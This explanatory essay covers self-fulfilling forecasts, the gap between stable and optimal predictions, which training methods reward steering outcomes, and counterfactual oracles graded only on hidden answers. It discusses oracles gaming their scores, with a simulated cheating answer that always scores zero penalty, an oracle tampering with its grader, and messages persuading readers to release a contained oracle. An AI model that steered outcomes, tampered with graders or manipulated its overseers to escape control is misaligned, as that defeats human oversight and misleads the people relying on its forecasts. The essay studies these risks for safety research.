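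They first show that no strictly proper scoring rule guarantees that a correct forecast scores best when the forecast affects the outcome. For any such rule and any forecast strictly between the extremes, they construct a case in which that forecast is the only correct one, yet another scores better. They start with a world in which every forecast comes true exactly, where some forecasts score better than others because they make the outcome more predictable. A very slight change in how the outcome responds to the forecast then leaves only the chosen forecast correct. This change barely affects the scores, so a forecast that scored better than the chosen one before still does, although it is now slightly incorrect.

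Their second result is that honesty is almost never optimal. If nature draws a smooth response function at random from any reasonably spread-out distribution, then with probability one no forecast strictly between the extremes is both correct and best-scoring. Squared error on a yes-or-no event shows why. Setting the derivative of the expected error to zero gives

p − f(p) = f′(p) × (p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope, the change in the event's probability per unit of change in the forecast. The left side is the dishonesty. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or happens to be exactly 50 percent, and either would be a coincidence.

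"Almost never exactly honest" is compatible with "nearly honest", so the size of the gap matters more. Let L be the largest slope anywhere on the scale. In the general case, with any number of outcomes, L is the most that the outcome probabilities can move per unit of movement in the forecast. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that the distance between the best-scoring forecast and the truth is at most

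L × (steepness of the score) ÷ (curvature of the score),

where "the score" means the expected score of an honest forecaster, as a function of the true probabilities. If L is below 1, there is only one fixed point, and the best-scoring forecast lies no further from it than the same bound divided by 1 − L.

For squared error with n outcomes, the first bound is L√((n − 1)/n), measured as the straight-line distance between lists of probabilities. For a yes-or-no event, the stated probability can therefore be off by at most L/2. For the campaign, L = 0.5, so the limit is 25 points, and the actual gap is 20. The logarithmic score has a tighter limit of about 0.22L, or 11 points for the campaign, and the campaign's gap under that score reaches the limit.

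These bounds are reassuring when the forecast has little influence. If the campaign's chance were 0.48 + 0.2p, the correct forecast would still be 60 percent, and the best-scoring one would be about 63 percent, with a true chance of about 61 percent. If an event's probability changes linearly with the forecast, and by only two points across the full range of forecasts, the best-scoring forecast will be off by at most one point.

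With two outcomes, for any L and any tolerance, some strictly proper scoring rule can in principle keep the gap within that tolerance. But the researchers prove that every such rule must penalize the same-sized mistake far more heavily in some parts of the scale than in others, and that this imbalance grows exponentially as the tolerance shrinks. They compare it to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two-thirds and a few cents near one-half. With three outcomes, some error remains under every proper rule, and for small L this error grows at least in proportion to L. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of possible next tokens, so if its predictions could affect which token came next, the two-outcome remedy would be of little use.

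To estimate typical errors, the researchers generated random linear responses for events with five possible outcomes and found the best forecast under squared error for 948 of them. The forecasts were an average distance of 0.10 from the truth, roughly equivalent to moving seven percentage points of probability from one outcome to another. Their average distance from the fixed point was 0.15. Those errors are substantial, but the responses were randomly generated in a toy model. Nobody has measured L for a real oracle, and without it we can't use the theorems to tell whether the problem is large.

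Boeken and colleagues show that ordinary accuracy scoring can reward false forecasts even when a forecast affects only which option is chosen, and not that option's chance of success. This can happen with conditional questions such as "How likely is this product to succeed if we launch it?" In an example they adapt from earlier work on decision markets, one option has a 50 percent chance of success and the other 25 percent, and the decision-maker picks whichever has the higher forecast. Honest forecasts lead to the first option and an expected squared error of 0.25. If the forecaster instead gives the better option a 20 percent chance, the decision-maker picks the worse one and the expected error falls to about 0.19. The false forecast doesn't add to the error because nobody tries the option it was about.

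They also prove that if people can respond to the forecasts in any way, ordinary proper scoring can't guarantee correct conditional forecasts, even for the option people choose. A guarantee requires either more knowledge of how people will respond or a different scoring method.

### Stable forecasts and optimal forecasts

Machine-learning researchers have names for the two answers in the campaign example. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) calls predictions performative if they influence the outcomes they aim to predict. It writes D(θ) for the distribution of data that results when people act on a model with parameters θ. A model is performatively optimal if it has the lowest expected error when each model is graded on its own D(θ). A model is performatively stable if no other model would have had lower expected error on the data that the stable model produced.

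In the campaign example, 0.6 is stable. Once the website publishes it, the campaign's chance is 60 percent, and no other forecast would have scored better given that chance. The optimal forecast, 1, isn't stable. Once the website publishes it, the chance is 80 percent, and given that chance, 0.8 would have scored better. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under a strictly proper rule, the stable forecasts are exactly the fixed points.

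Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference between stable and optimal forecasts with a biased coin whose bias depends partly on the forecast. In one case, the probability of heads is 0.6 + 0.2p, where p is the forecast probability of heads. The stable forecast is 75 percent. The optimal forecast is about 83 percent, and heads then comes up about 77 percent of the time. They also prove that stable and optimal models lie close together if the data respond only mildly to the model and the loss function is well-behaved and has enough curvature. This agrees with the 2023 bounds, under which a predictor with weak influence gains little by steering the outcome.

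Perdomo's 2025 paper proves that when forecasts strongly influence outcomes, a forecaster can pass every calibration test, and therefore be stable, yet have the highest expected error of any forecaster being compared. Suppose an event happens with exactly the probability announced. A forecaster who always announces 50 percent is perfectly calibrated, and no alternative does better on the resulting data. But the expected squared error is 0.25, the highest possible here, while a forecaster who announced 0 or 100 percent would never be wrong.

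Perdomo treats this as a defect of stability, since a forecaster could do better by steering events. Oesterheld and colleagues, by contrast, prefer an oracle that reports fixed points without optimizing its choice among them, because users could rely on its forecasts and it would have no incentive to favor a particular outcome. The two papers use the same mathematics but differ on whether someone who asks for a forecast also wants the forecaster to change the world. People who consult an oracle usually don't. But a stable forecast can still be disastrous, as with the untreated patient, and whether training leads a predictor to the stable answer or the optimal one depends on whether the training procedure accounts for the forecast's influence.

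## Which training methods lead a predictor to that answer?

On the crowdfunding website, two ordinary ways of learning can end at different answers. If the website publishes the forecast p, a campaign's chance of success is f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5p. Suppose it covers many similar campaigns and first gives each a 10 percent chance. Then 35 percent succeed. A learner that treats this figure as a plain fact about campaigns retrains on it and publishes 35 percent. Now 47.5 percent succeed, so it publishes 47.5 percent, then 53.75 percent, and so on. Each round halves the remaining distance to 60 percent, the only correct forecast, so the learner's forecasts converge to it.

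Another learner publishes many different forecasts, records the average penalty after each, and keeps the forecast with the lowest average. For these campaigns, that forecast is 100 percent, even though a fifth of them fail after it is published. The learner can find it without a theory about backers, as long as it has tried high forecasts and recorded their penalties.

### Two derivatives

Developers usually train models by gradient descent. The software calculates the derivative of the penalty to find whether a slightly higher or lower output would reduce it, then takes a small step in that direction. When a forecast affects its outcome, the software could use either of two derivatives.

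The expected squared error is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), where q is the event's actual probability. If we hold q constant, the derivative is 2(p − q). Putting in the probability that the forecast in fact produced gives

2(p − f(p)) = p − 0.6,

which is zero at 60 percent. If we let q change with the forecast, there is an extra term:

2(p − f(p)) + f′(p) × (1 − 2p) = (p − 0.6) + (0.5 − p) = −0.1.

The full derivative is negative everywhere, so a higher forecast always lowers the expected error. At a forecast of 80 percent, the derivative that holds the outcome constant is +0.2, so a learner following it would lower its forecast toward the observed success rate of 70 percent, while one following the full derivative would keep raising it.

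The same split exists for models with any number of parameters. *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, a survey by Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), writes the full gradient as a sum of two such terms. Ordinary training uses only the term that holds the data constant, so it can only find the stable answer.

Training leaves the other term out without any special effort. After each campaign the website records a 1 or a 0, and the software differentiates the squared difference between the forecast and that number. At a forecast of 80 percent, the derivative is −0.4 after a success and +1.6 after a failure. Successes happen 70 percent of the time, so the average is +0.2, which is the derivative with the outcome held constant. In a follow-up to their post on oracles, Treutlein and Hudson show that this holds for proper scoring rules in general. They say such a learner has a "stop-gradient",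 a programming term for an instruction to treat a quantity as constant when calculating a derivative.

Demski, the parable's author, pointed out that a small enough step of gradient descent improves the expected score in offline training but may not in online training, where each step relies on the future resembling the past in some relevant way. For example, if the website lowers its forecast from 80 to 70 percent, its expected error rises from 0.22 to 0.23.

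Ordinary updates leave out how the data shift as the model changes, but developers can add a term that accounts for this. *Performative gradient descent*, the method in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (2021), starts with some rounds of ordinary updates, uses them to estimate the shift, and then adds that estimate to each later step.

### Being told the answer and being told the score

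Demski distinguished predictors from reinforcement learners by the feedback they receive. A predictor, in his sense, receives the answer it should have given, and training adjusts it so that it would have been more likely to give that answer. A reinforcement learner receives only a score for the answer it gave. To improve, it has to compare the scores of different answers, and those scores include any effect each answer had on the outcome.

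Demski thought the usual name for the safer category, supervised learning, was not quite right. That name normally implies inputs paired with labels, but a program that learns to generate text like its training text is also shown what it should have produced. He considered "imitative learning" but disliked how close it was to the existing term "imitation learning".

The two derivatives make his distinction precise. Policy gradient methods, a common kind of reinforcement learning, vary the model's answers at random and make the better-scoring ones more likely. On average, these updates follow the full derivative. Q-learning, another kind, estimates the score each answer will earn and favors the answer with the highest estimate. Treutlein and Hudson point out that both would lead to the optimal forecast, which for the website is 100 percent.

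Kehrenberg and colleagues explain in their survey why finding this answer usually takes more work. Retraining needs data only from the model in use, but finding the optimum requires learning how the world would respond to other models. If the website has published 60 percent for every campaign, its records don't show what happens when it publishes 100 percent. Reinforcement learning gets that information by varying the model's answers.

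Developers can easily misjudge which kind of training they are doing. Lukas Finnveden raised this with John Maxwell, who had argued that the Predict-O-Matic would not look for self-fulfilling predictions. Finnveden imagined developers who have a machine predict the future, wait, and then grade the prediction against what happened. They might believe they were doing supervised learning when their training was closer to reinforcement learning. Maxwell replied that gradient descent does not "play the future forward" to compute the effect of an answer.

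Maxwell was right that the gradient leaves out a forecast's effect on the outcome. But the website's retraining shows that a learner can still reach a self-fulfilling answer by being retrained on outcomes that its own forecasts have changed. Gradient descent doesn't tend to favor whichever answer makes events easiest to predict.

The distinction matters in practice because developers now train language models to forecast by reinforcement learning. Levy (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, used GRPO, which generates several answers to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. GRPO does not reward steering if the event was over before training began, because no answer can change it, so f′ is zero and the two derivatives are equal. Levy's data included events that had already been resolved.

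Even if a published answer did affect the event, GRPO would create little incentive to steer it if the software graded a whole group of forecasts against one outcome. If publishing one forecast made the event more likely, this would change the grades of all of them, so the effect would mostly drop out when GRPO compared them. The update would be close to the one with the outcome held constant. The full incentive to steer would return if each answer had its own audience and outcome, as when a chatbot gives different users different forecasts of whether they will finish a course.

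Regret, the gap between a learner's score and that of the best alternative, can be defined in two ways. Treutlein and Hudson compare the learner with an expert who knows how likely the event is after the learner's forecast, but whose own forecast nobody hears. They prove that, under mild conditions, the learner's average regret goes to zero only if its average error about the probabilities does too. If regret instead compares the learner's score with what it would have scored by publishing a different forecast, only the optimal forecast has zero regret.

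### What a learner that ignores its influence can end up predicting

Retraining looks better in the campaign example than it does in general, because that example has one correct forecast and the learner converges on it. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges if the penalty function is smooth and curved enough and the data don't respond too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Neural networks generally don't meet the curvature condition. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe two kinds of result that relax it. One drops the condition but guarantees only that training reaches a point where the gradient is small. The other guarantees convergence when the data respond only to the model's outputs and the penalty is suitably curved as a function of those outputs rather than of the parameters, which is a much easier condition for neural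 networks to meet.

When several forecasts would be correct, the starting point affects which one retraining reaches. In the newspaper's bank-run example, retraining moves to the correct forecast of 10 percent if it starts below 60 percent, and to the one at 90 percent if it starts above 60. A small difference in the first forecast can therefore determine whether depositors end up with a sound bank or a failed one, even though training doesn't favor either outcome.

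Retraining can also converge on the forecast with the worst score. Suppose a campaign's chance of success were 0.1 + 0.8p, where p is the forecast. Retraining would move steadily to 50 percent, where the expected squared error is 0.25. Forecasts of 0 and 100 percent would each have an expected squared error of only 0.10. *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that in some problems the only stable model has the highest expected error of any model, by an arbitrarily large margin.

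Stuart Armstrong, one of the researchers who proposed the toy market, compared four oracle designs in a simulation. On each turn, an oracle publishes a number x between −5 and 5. The program draws an outcome from a bell curve whose average and spread depend on x, and the penalty is the squared difference between the outcome and x. Armstrong set the average to equal x at two fixed points, −2 and 4. The outcome is noisier at 4, with a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1. He also added a cheating answer at 2.5, which always gets a penalty of zero, to represent an output that hacks the grading or tricks its reader.

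The simplest design publishes the average of all past outcomes. Armstrong ran it 1,000 times for 10,000 turns each. The searching designs spend their first 1,000 turns trying every permitted answer in rotation, then stick with the one that had the lowest average penalty. The last design also averages outcomes, but learns only from turns on which its answer is hidden and replaced by 0, which happens one time in ten.

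| Design | Where it settled | Expected squared error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average of past outcomes | 4 in 69.3% of runs, −5 in 30.7% | 16 at 4, 9 at −5 |
| Search over 11 whole numbers | −2 in 50.3% of runs, −3 in 49.7% | 1 at either |
| Search over 101 numbers | 2.5, the cheating answer | 0 |
| Average of outcomes after hidden answers | 1 | 1 when hidden |

The averaging oracle usually settled on the noisy correct forecast, where its penalty was higher than while it was still learning. The correct forecast at −2 is much better, but it is a repulsive fixed point, so the oracle could not stay there. Below −2, outcomes tend to be lower than the forecast, which lowers the next forecast. Three-tenths of the possible starting points lie in that region, which fits the 30.7 percent of runs that got stuck at −5, the lowest answer Armstrong allowed. Outcomes there averaged −8, so those forecasts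 were wrong.

The searches did better on the measure they optimized, and the wider search did best by gaming that measure with the answer 2.5. Limiting the oracle to 11 answers prevented this only because 2.5 was not among them. Even with that limit, about half of the runs chose −3, an incorrect forecast that is always followed by −4, because that outcome is perfectly predictable and the total penalty is the same as at −2.

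The oracle that learned from hidden answers converged on 1, the average outcome when the published number is 0. Armstrong gives the expected penalty for an answer x as (x − 1)², but this omits the variance of the outcome, which is 1. The correct penalty is (x − 1)² + 1, which is still lowest at x = 1 but can't go below 1. A forecast of 1 is right on average if nobody sees it, but if people do see it, the outcome averages 2.

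Armstrong designed both the response and the cheat, so his numbers don't measure how common such traps are. But the oracle that was unaware of its own influence did worst, so that ignorance is not a safeguard by itself.

Vanessa Kosoy made a similar point about a Bayesian learner, using a model posted in the discussion of the parable. In each round, outcome A happens 99 percent of the time if the machine predicts A, and outcome B always happens if it predicts B. The machine is designed as if A had a fixed chance in every round, whatever it predicts. It estimates that chance from past outcomes and randomly predicts A with that probability. Kosoy had the machine sample its predictions because it could not list the probability of every possible text for something as long as a president's speech.

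Suppose the machine's estimate of the probability of A settles at r. It then predicts A in a fraction r of the rounds, and A happens in a fraction 0.99r of them. Because the machine learns to match the observed frequency, its estimate can settle only if r = 0.99r, so r must be zero. In the long run the machine always predicts B, and B always happens. The machine reaches this result without representing its own influence or searching for an answer that will come true.

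In Kosoy's example, if the machine initially gives every possible chance of A equal weight, its average estimate takes more than 10³⁰ rounds to fall from 50 to 25 percent. If A followed only half of the predictions of A, the same fall would take only seven rounds. Kosoy argued, perhaps correctly, that any realistic learner must approximate Bayesian inference in some sense and so would probably show the same drift. The speed of the drift, however, depends on how unequally the two predictions fulfill themselves.

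### Selection over many rounds

So far the learners have been graded on one answer at a time. Some training rules favor success over many rounds even though each update depends on only one round. A commenter called Ofer gave the simple example of a rule that checks, at the end of each round, whether the model achieved its goal. If it did, the rule leaves the model unchanged. If not, the rule replaces all the model's parameters with random ones.

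Under a rule that replaces a model when it fails a round, a model that fails one round in ten will last about ten rounds, and one that fails one in a thousand will last about a thousand. A model would last longer if it could make later questions easier, for example by bankrupting a company that is hard to predict. After enough rounds, we should expect to find a model that keeps succeeding by whatever means, including its influence on future rounds, even though the rule doesn't take future rounds into account.

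Another participant pointed out that online gradient descent works differently, and Ofer agreed. Gradient descent calculates how the current penalty would change if the parameters were slightly different. If a model gives a worse answer now that improves its later scores, the current gradient pushes it away from that answer, and the later improvement doesn't reinforce it. Ofer thought his argument still applied to evolutionary algorithms, which copy whole models that have done well. Evan Hubinger cautioned that gradient descent might still produce a model that optimizes for later rounds, even without rewarding it for doing so, if such a model is simpler or easier to find than one that doesn't.

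*Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this difference experimentally. It calls an incentive "present" if some behavior would improve performance, and "hidden" if the learner still wouldn't learn that behavior, however much capacity and training it had. Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive even if the developers measure performance the same way.

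In one supervised test, a learner predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best current prediction is zero for both. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for a particular one of them, the other will be exactly zero on the next turn. Predicting more than 0.5 raises the current expected squared error by at least 0.25 but reduces the error later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent passed the test because they almost never made that prediction.

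The researchers then added population-based training, in which many learners train side by side and the software periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Learners often failed the test when the population was large, and replacing learners more frequently also made failure more common. Each learner still used the same gradient descent, but the software now copied learners that had benefited from their own earlier predictions.

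A second test used a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns half a point more on the current turn but lowers the next turn's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent's objective to count only the current reward, so it should defect. Agents did defect after ordinary training, but they often cooperated after population-based training.

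This happened even when the software compared learners after every turn, before a learner could benefit from cooperating on that turn. Krueger and colleagues suggest that the selection was picking up a correlation. A learner that is cooperating now probably also cooperated on the previous turn, so it tends to be receiving the benefits of that earlier cooperation.

Q-learning, though supposedly short-sighted, could produce the same mistake without a population. In 10 of 30 runs, the agent learned to cooperate most of the time. To get this result, the researchers had to give the agent an artificial memory of mutual defection and start it just after a cooperative move. Without these starting conditions, it always learned to defect.

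Their remedy, context swapping, moves each learner to a different copy of the environment on every turn, so the later benefits of its actions go to another learner. This returned the results of both tests to nearly those of ordinary training, although agents still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time with ten learners and selection after every turn. It also eliminated the Q-learning failures.

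Context swapping failed in a more elaborate simulation of a news site, where showing users an article increased their interest in similar articles and affected how often they came back. Population-based training made the recommender more accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests more and the mix of users faster. This extra change appeared only among recommenders that were more than 60 percent accurate. Context swapping had little effect on the extra change, perhaps because the copies of the site became different enough to need different recommendations.

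These experiments test whether a predictor stays myopic or influences later questions, but not whether it steers the answer to the present question. Selection among trained models can reward that steering too. Treutlein and Hudson warn that if developers search for the training settings with the highest total score during use, the search will favor settings that get around the stop-gradient.

In the website example, a small change to retraining is enough. Suppose one version retrains normally and another adds ten percentage points to the success rate it observes. The normal version settles on a prediction of 60 percent, with an expected error of 0.24. The biased version settles on a prediction of 80 percent, with a true success rate of 70 percent and an expected error of 0.22. A developer who keeps the version with the lower error will keep the biased one, and may think of the extra ten points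 as a useful correction.

Later research has added far more theory than measurement. Kehrenberg and colleagues found that only a small part of the work on performative prediction includes real-world experiments. Most studies take an existing data set and add an invented rule for how people respond to the model. Real tests are difficult because an organization usually sees how people respond only to the model it has deployed, and that response can be slow. People turned down for a bank loan may take years to change their finances and apply again.

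## Can an oracle learn only from answers that nobody read?

A predictor gains nothing from steering events if its developers grade it only on answers that had no chance to influence anyone. But answers that nobody reads are useless, so in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, Armstrong and O'Rourke propose hiding a small, random share of an oracle's answers, grading only those, and letting people read the rest. They call this design a counterfactual oracle.

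Suppose someone asks for a company's profit next year. The oracle passes its answer to a machine that hides it while a random draw decides whether an erasure occurs, with a chance of, say, one in a hundred. If there is no erasure, the oracle gets a reward of zero, and the operators shut it down before reading the answer. If there is an erasure, no person ever sees the answer. An automatic system stores it, waits for the year to pass, looks up the profit in a source the operators named beforehand, and rewards the oracle according to a proper scoring rule.

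The design is meant to work even for an extremely intelligent oracle that would do anything for reward, so it shuts the oracle down before anyone reads the answer. By the time a message could persuade someone to release the oracle, its reward is already fixed at zero.

### Why the best answer ignores its readers

Let o be the oracle's answer, F the actual profit, and I a number that is 1 after an erasure and 0 otherwise. With squared error, the reward is −I × (F − o)². If E stands for an erasure and m for the average profit when one occurs, the expected reward is

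−P(E) × [(variance of F given E) + (m − o)²].

The oracle can't change P(E), because the draw is random. It can't change the variance or m either, because nobody reads the answer when an erasure occurs. Only the last term depends on the answer, and it is smallest when o = m. The best answer is therefore the expected outcome given that nobody reads the answer, and the same is true under any strictly proper scoring rule.

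Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, describe a trusted system that predicts that a company's shares will be worthless in a week. The prediction drives the company into bankruptcy, and under ordinary grading the system gets full marks. A counterfactual oracle would gain nothing from this prediction, because its reward is zero if people read the prediction, and if they don't, the company survives and the prediction gets a bad grade. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) makes the general point that whenever the oracle has an incentive to influence the world, it lacks the ability to do so.

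The proof needs some assumptions. The oracle must be myopic, since otherwise it could use an answer that people read today to make a later, graded question easier. It must be able to affect the grading only through the accuracy of its answer. It must also be unable to predict the draw. If it could, it would have no reason to be accurate in the 99 cases out of 100 that people read, because those earn zero whatever it answers.

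### A forecast for a world without the forecast

Armstrong and O'Rourke tried the design on their toy market, which has 26 fictional companies. If nobody sees a forecast, the companies earn 25, 24, 23 and so on down to 0. If people see a forecast x, a company that would have earned b earns 0.7b + 0.6x. The oracle was a small neural network with one hidden layer of 128 units, and it learned only from erasures.

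The network's error fell to zero on hidden forecasts but not on published ones. It had learned to forecast b, and a company earns 1.3b once people hear that forecast. For the company with b = 6, the oracle forecasts 6 and the actual profit is 7.8, while the self-fulfilling forecast would have been 10.5. If people ask about every company equally often, the mean squared error on published forecasts is about 19, and more training of the same kind would not reduce it.

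This error follows from the design, because the oracle predicts what would happen if nobody read its answer, and anyone who reads the answer is no longer in that situation. Someone who knew how investors respond could correct each forecast by multiplying it by 1.3, but would have to keep the result private, because publishing the corrected forecast of 7.8 would raise the profit again, to 8.88.

People want this kind of forecast when they ask for warnings. Koen Holtman points out in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) that if we ask an oracle about future risks, we hope its predictions will be self-defeating. The CDC's Ebola projection was such a warning. Training would not penalize a counterfactual oracle for a warning that worked, because the oracle is scored only on occasions when nobody read the warning.

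The design does not guarantee that published answers are harmless. The doctors who treat a patient only if the published chance of survival is above 20 percent might also withhold treatment when they see no forecast. The oracle will then correctly learn to answer 1 percent, and doctors who read that will withhold treatment too. The oracle has no incentive to bring this about, but its answer is still self-fulfilling. The outcome therefore depends heavily on what people do without an answer. In his simulation of four oracle designs, Armstrong simply assumed that they would see the number 0.

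When an erasure occurs, people also have to do something that allows the answer to be graded. Armstrong and O'Rourke note that asking whether a medical treatment will work is informative only if doctors try the treatment when an erasure occurs. Armstrong's 2019 post *Contest*, which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, gives an example of how to handle this. A funder must choose among a million AI safety projects, and commits to funding two random teams for a year and comparing them if an erasure occurs. The oracle then names the team it expects to beat its rivals most consistently.

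The cryptographer Wei Dai won $350 for the best questions to ask a counterfactual oracle. One of them asked the oracle to predict the best posts that would appear on an AI safety forum during some future period if nobody saw its answer. A program would automatically score how similar the predicted posts were to the posts that readers actually rated highest. Assuming that nobody sees the answer is an advantage here, because the oracle then gives researchers early access to the work they would have done without it.

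Operators who want to know what happens after people hear a forecast can put the forecast into the question. They could commit to publishing 6 themselves whenever an erasure occurs, and ask what the profit would be in that case. If investors reacted as they do to the oracle's own forecasts, the best answer would be 7.8. By trying other numbers, the operators could find the self-fulfilling forecast, 10.5. If there were several such forecasts, people rather than the oracle would choose among them. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) divides the work similarly. Its predictor estimates what would follow from publishing a given prediction, without being trained on those consequences, and a separate part of the system chooses among the self-fulfilling predictions by criteria that people can audit.

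*Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory* (2026) objects more fundamentally to removing the oracle's influence. People consult an oracle because they want its answers to move them, so the paper tries to keep that influence and remove the oracle's choice among self-fulfilling answers. This is reasonable for a business forecast but less attractive if the oracle might be able to write something dangerous, which was Armstrong and O'Rourke's concern.

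### Versions without a reward

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong whether the design needed a reward or whether a plain sequence predictor would do. Armstrong replied that a sequence predictor would do. The predictor receives a record of past observations and its own past predictions, with a special mark wherever an erasure occurred. To get a new forecast, the operators add that mark to the end of the record, whether or not they plan to hide the forecast, and ask for the most accurate prediction of the next observation. If erasures leak no information, the probability of the next observation then doesn't depend on the prediction.

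Armstrong noticed that the operators could also ask for a forecast without the mark and compare the two. In the toy market, the forecast with the mark is 6 and the only correct forecast without it is 10.5. The gap of 4.5 roughly indicates how much the answer could move the outcome. A small gap is weaker evidence about the answer's influence, because in the bank example both forecasts might be "it will hold", although "it will fail" would also come true if announced.

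Wei Dai later restated the design in machine learning terms, as supervised learning in which the oracle's output can't affect the correct answer, or label, used to score it. People may look at the question while they prepare the label, but not at the oracle's output. The oracle keeps learning during use so that it can adjust as the world changes. The developers pick the training questions at random from the questions people ask, and an erasure means that they have picked the current one.

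Wei Dai noted that Christiano had written about the same idea under the name "counterfactual oversight", which Wei Dai described as a counterfactual oracle applied to imitating people. Christiano was addressing a more ordinary problem, that training data go out of date and may contain patterns that don't hold when people use the system. If the developers choose the training cases at random after the system has responded, and the system can't predict their choice, it can't distinguish training from use. Good behavior in training should therefore carry over to use. Christiano thought this was overkill for most purposes and expected researchers to find a less demanding method, but he wanted to know that a robust solution existed for extreme cases.

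Training on old records also uses outcomes that the oracle did not influence. Hudson and Treutlein point out that it may nevertheless produce a different oracle. Erasures train it on the very questions where its answer would normally have affected the outcome, while old records contain no such questions, so they leave open how the oracle will treat them. (Language models learn mostly from text that people had already written, which makes them at best approximate counterfactual oracles.)

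Hospitals face a similar problem. Suppose some patients have a 40 percent risk of an emergency admission, and doctors who see this figure intervene and halve the risk. If the hospital retrains its model on those patients, the model will predict a risk of 20 percent, and the doctors may stop intervening. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) proposes withholding risk scores for a random group of patients and updating the model on that group alone. Using patients whose doctors saw a score and chose not to treat them isn't enough, because those patients aren't a random sample.

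This method requires withholding answers from some people, and in medicine those people may be sick. If the group without scores is too small, the updated model is inaccurate, and if it is too large, many patients lose the benefit of a score. The 2022 paper argues that withholding scores can still be the more ethical choice, because the alternatives make the scores inaccurate for everyone. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) is more cautious. It argues that withholding scores must not expose patients to an unacceptable risk of harm, but accepts that doing so may be the only workable way to update a model if the hospital has no record of how doctors responded to the scores.

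### Rare feedback and accidental messages

In a 2019 comment on the proposal, Michaël Trazzi worried that such an oracle would learn too slowly. If one answer in a hundred is graded, the oracle needs about 100,000 questions to get 1,000 grades, and people will read some 99,000 ungraded answers along the way. Trazzi also thought that giving zero reward for the ungraded answers could disrupt the oracle's training so badly that it never learned anything.

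The zeros do less harm than that in the long run, because they multiply the average reward of every answer by the same factor, so the best answer stays the best. But they can mislead an oracle early on. If the grade is the negative squared error, zero is a perfect score. An answer that the oracle has given 100 times has a 37 percent chance of never having received a real grade, so a terrible answer could look perfect for quite a while. Wei Dai suggested skipping the update when there is no erasure, instead of recording a zero, and Trazzi agreed that this would solve the problem.

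It would not produce more grades. Trazzi thought the oracle couldn't learn from such rare grades during use, which left only the usual practice of training a model and then deploying it. Wei Dai suggested training the oracle on other data first and then using erasures to keep it up to date. Trazzi agreed this should work. Wei Dai considered the new part of the design to be the rule that nobody sees an answer the oracle will learn from until the question has been resolved.

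In *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems*, Holtman proposes a more radical design, an oracle that plans its answers in a model of the world where people always see a blank screen, so the answers don't have to be erased in reality. It is hard for the oracle to learn how people react to a blank screen if they never see one. Holtman suggests using the occasions when people received an answer to an unrelated question, since that answer told them as little about the present question as a blank screen would. This could avoid many real erasures, but it gives up the simple guarantee that random hiding provides, and the answers are only as good as the model.

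Trazzi also worried about safety. An oracle that rarely gets feedback has to try out answers more or less at random, and one of them might persuade its readers to release it. Shutting the oracle down wouldn't prevent this, because the message would still be there to read. Another commenter replied that nothing in the training pushes toward such messages, and that the chance of producing one at random is infinitesimal. That seems right for an oracle that begins by producing random characters, but it is less reassuring for one that begins as a fluent language model, whose guesses are readable and sometimes persuasive from the start. Training the oracle on ordinary questions first would make it more accurate, but wouldn't rule out dangerous answers.

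### Is the grader secure?

The proof treats the grade as a mathematical function of the answer and the outcome. Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, objected that a real grade comes from a physical machine, which an extremely intelligent oracle might tamper with. The best-scoring behavior might then be to alter the machine so that it always marks the oracle's answers correct. Nobody would be watching, because nobody may look at the answer during an erasure. Turner thought the scheme merely moved the difficulty from keeping the oracle in its box to keeping it out of the grader.

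Wei Dai replied that the grader can be extremely simple. The oracle's output sits in a memory buffer, and a short program subtracts it from an independently produced label. This setup offers far less to attack than a human reader does. Another participant added that gradient descent doesn't search for ways to tamper with the grader, so the real danger was that training might happen to produce a model that does.

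Wei Dai then explained why this would be hard to rule out. One model might try to minimize the true distance between its answer and the label, while another might try to minimize the number that the grader displays. The two behave identically in every training episode without tampering, so developers can't use the grades to tell them apart. Even the first model might try to change the label. The developers need a consequence-blind predictor, a model that acts as if it had no influence on the label even if it does. Wei Dai called this a rather unnatural kind of agent. He later added a note to his original post saying he no longer believed that secure grading made tampering and self-fulfilling predictions impossible.

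Turner's objection therefore refutes the claim that the design is safe at any level of intelligence. It matters much less for a forecaster like the network in the toy market, which cannot reach the grader and has no model of it. For such systems, erasure does remove the ordinary incentive to steer.

### Asking again

After an erasure, the person who asked the question still wants the answer and would naturally ask again, but Armstrong and O'Rourke forbid this. If the first oracle expects people to put its question to a second one after an erasure, its best answer takes the second oracle's influence into account.

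In the toy market, suppose that one answer in ten is hidden, and that the operators ask a second time if the first answer is hidden, but never a third time. The second oracle predicts a profit of 6. The first oracle is graded on a world in which people have a 90% chance of hearing that prediction. The profit is 7.8 if they hear it and 6 if they don't, so the first oracle's best answer is 0.9 × 7.8 + 0.1 × 6 = 7.62. If the operators instead keep asking until they get an answer they can read, the only consistent answer is 10.5, however often answers are hidden, so the design has no effect.

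A single repetition can also be harmless. One reader imagined a person who will succeed at something unless an oracle predicts failure. The second oracle predicts success, so the person succeeds, and the first oracle also predicts success. But if the person never stops asking, "you will fail" becomes a consistent answer too, because every hidden answer leads to another that the person reads and believes.

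A ban would be hard to enforce. Hudson and Treutlein expect operators to want answers to all their questions, and to rephrase a hidden question or split it into parts. Even honest operators could cause trouble by asking related questions. For example, an oracle's forecast of a company's profit may be hidden while people read its forecast of the company's sales.

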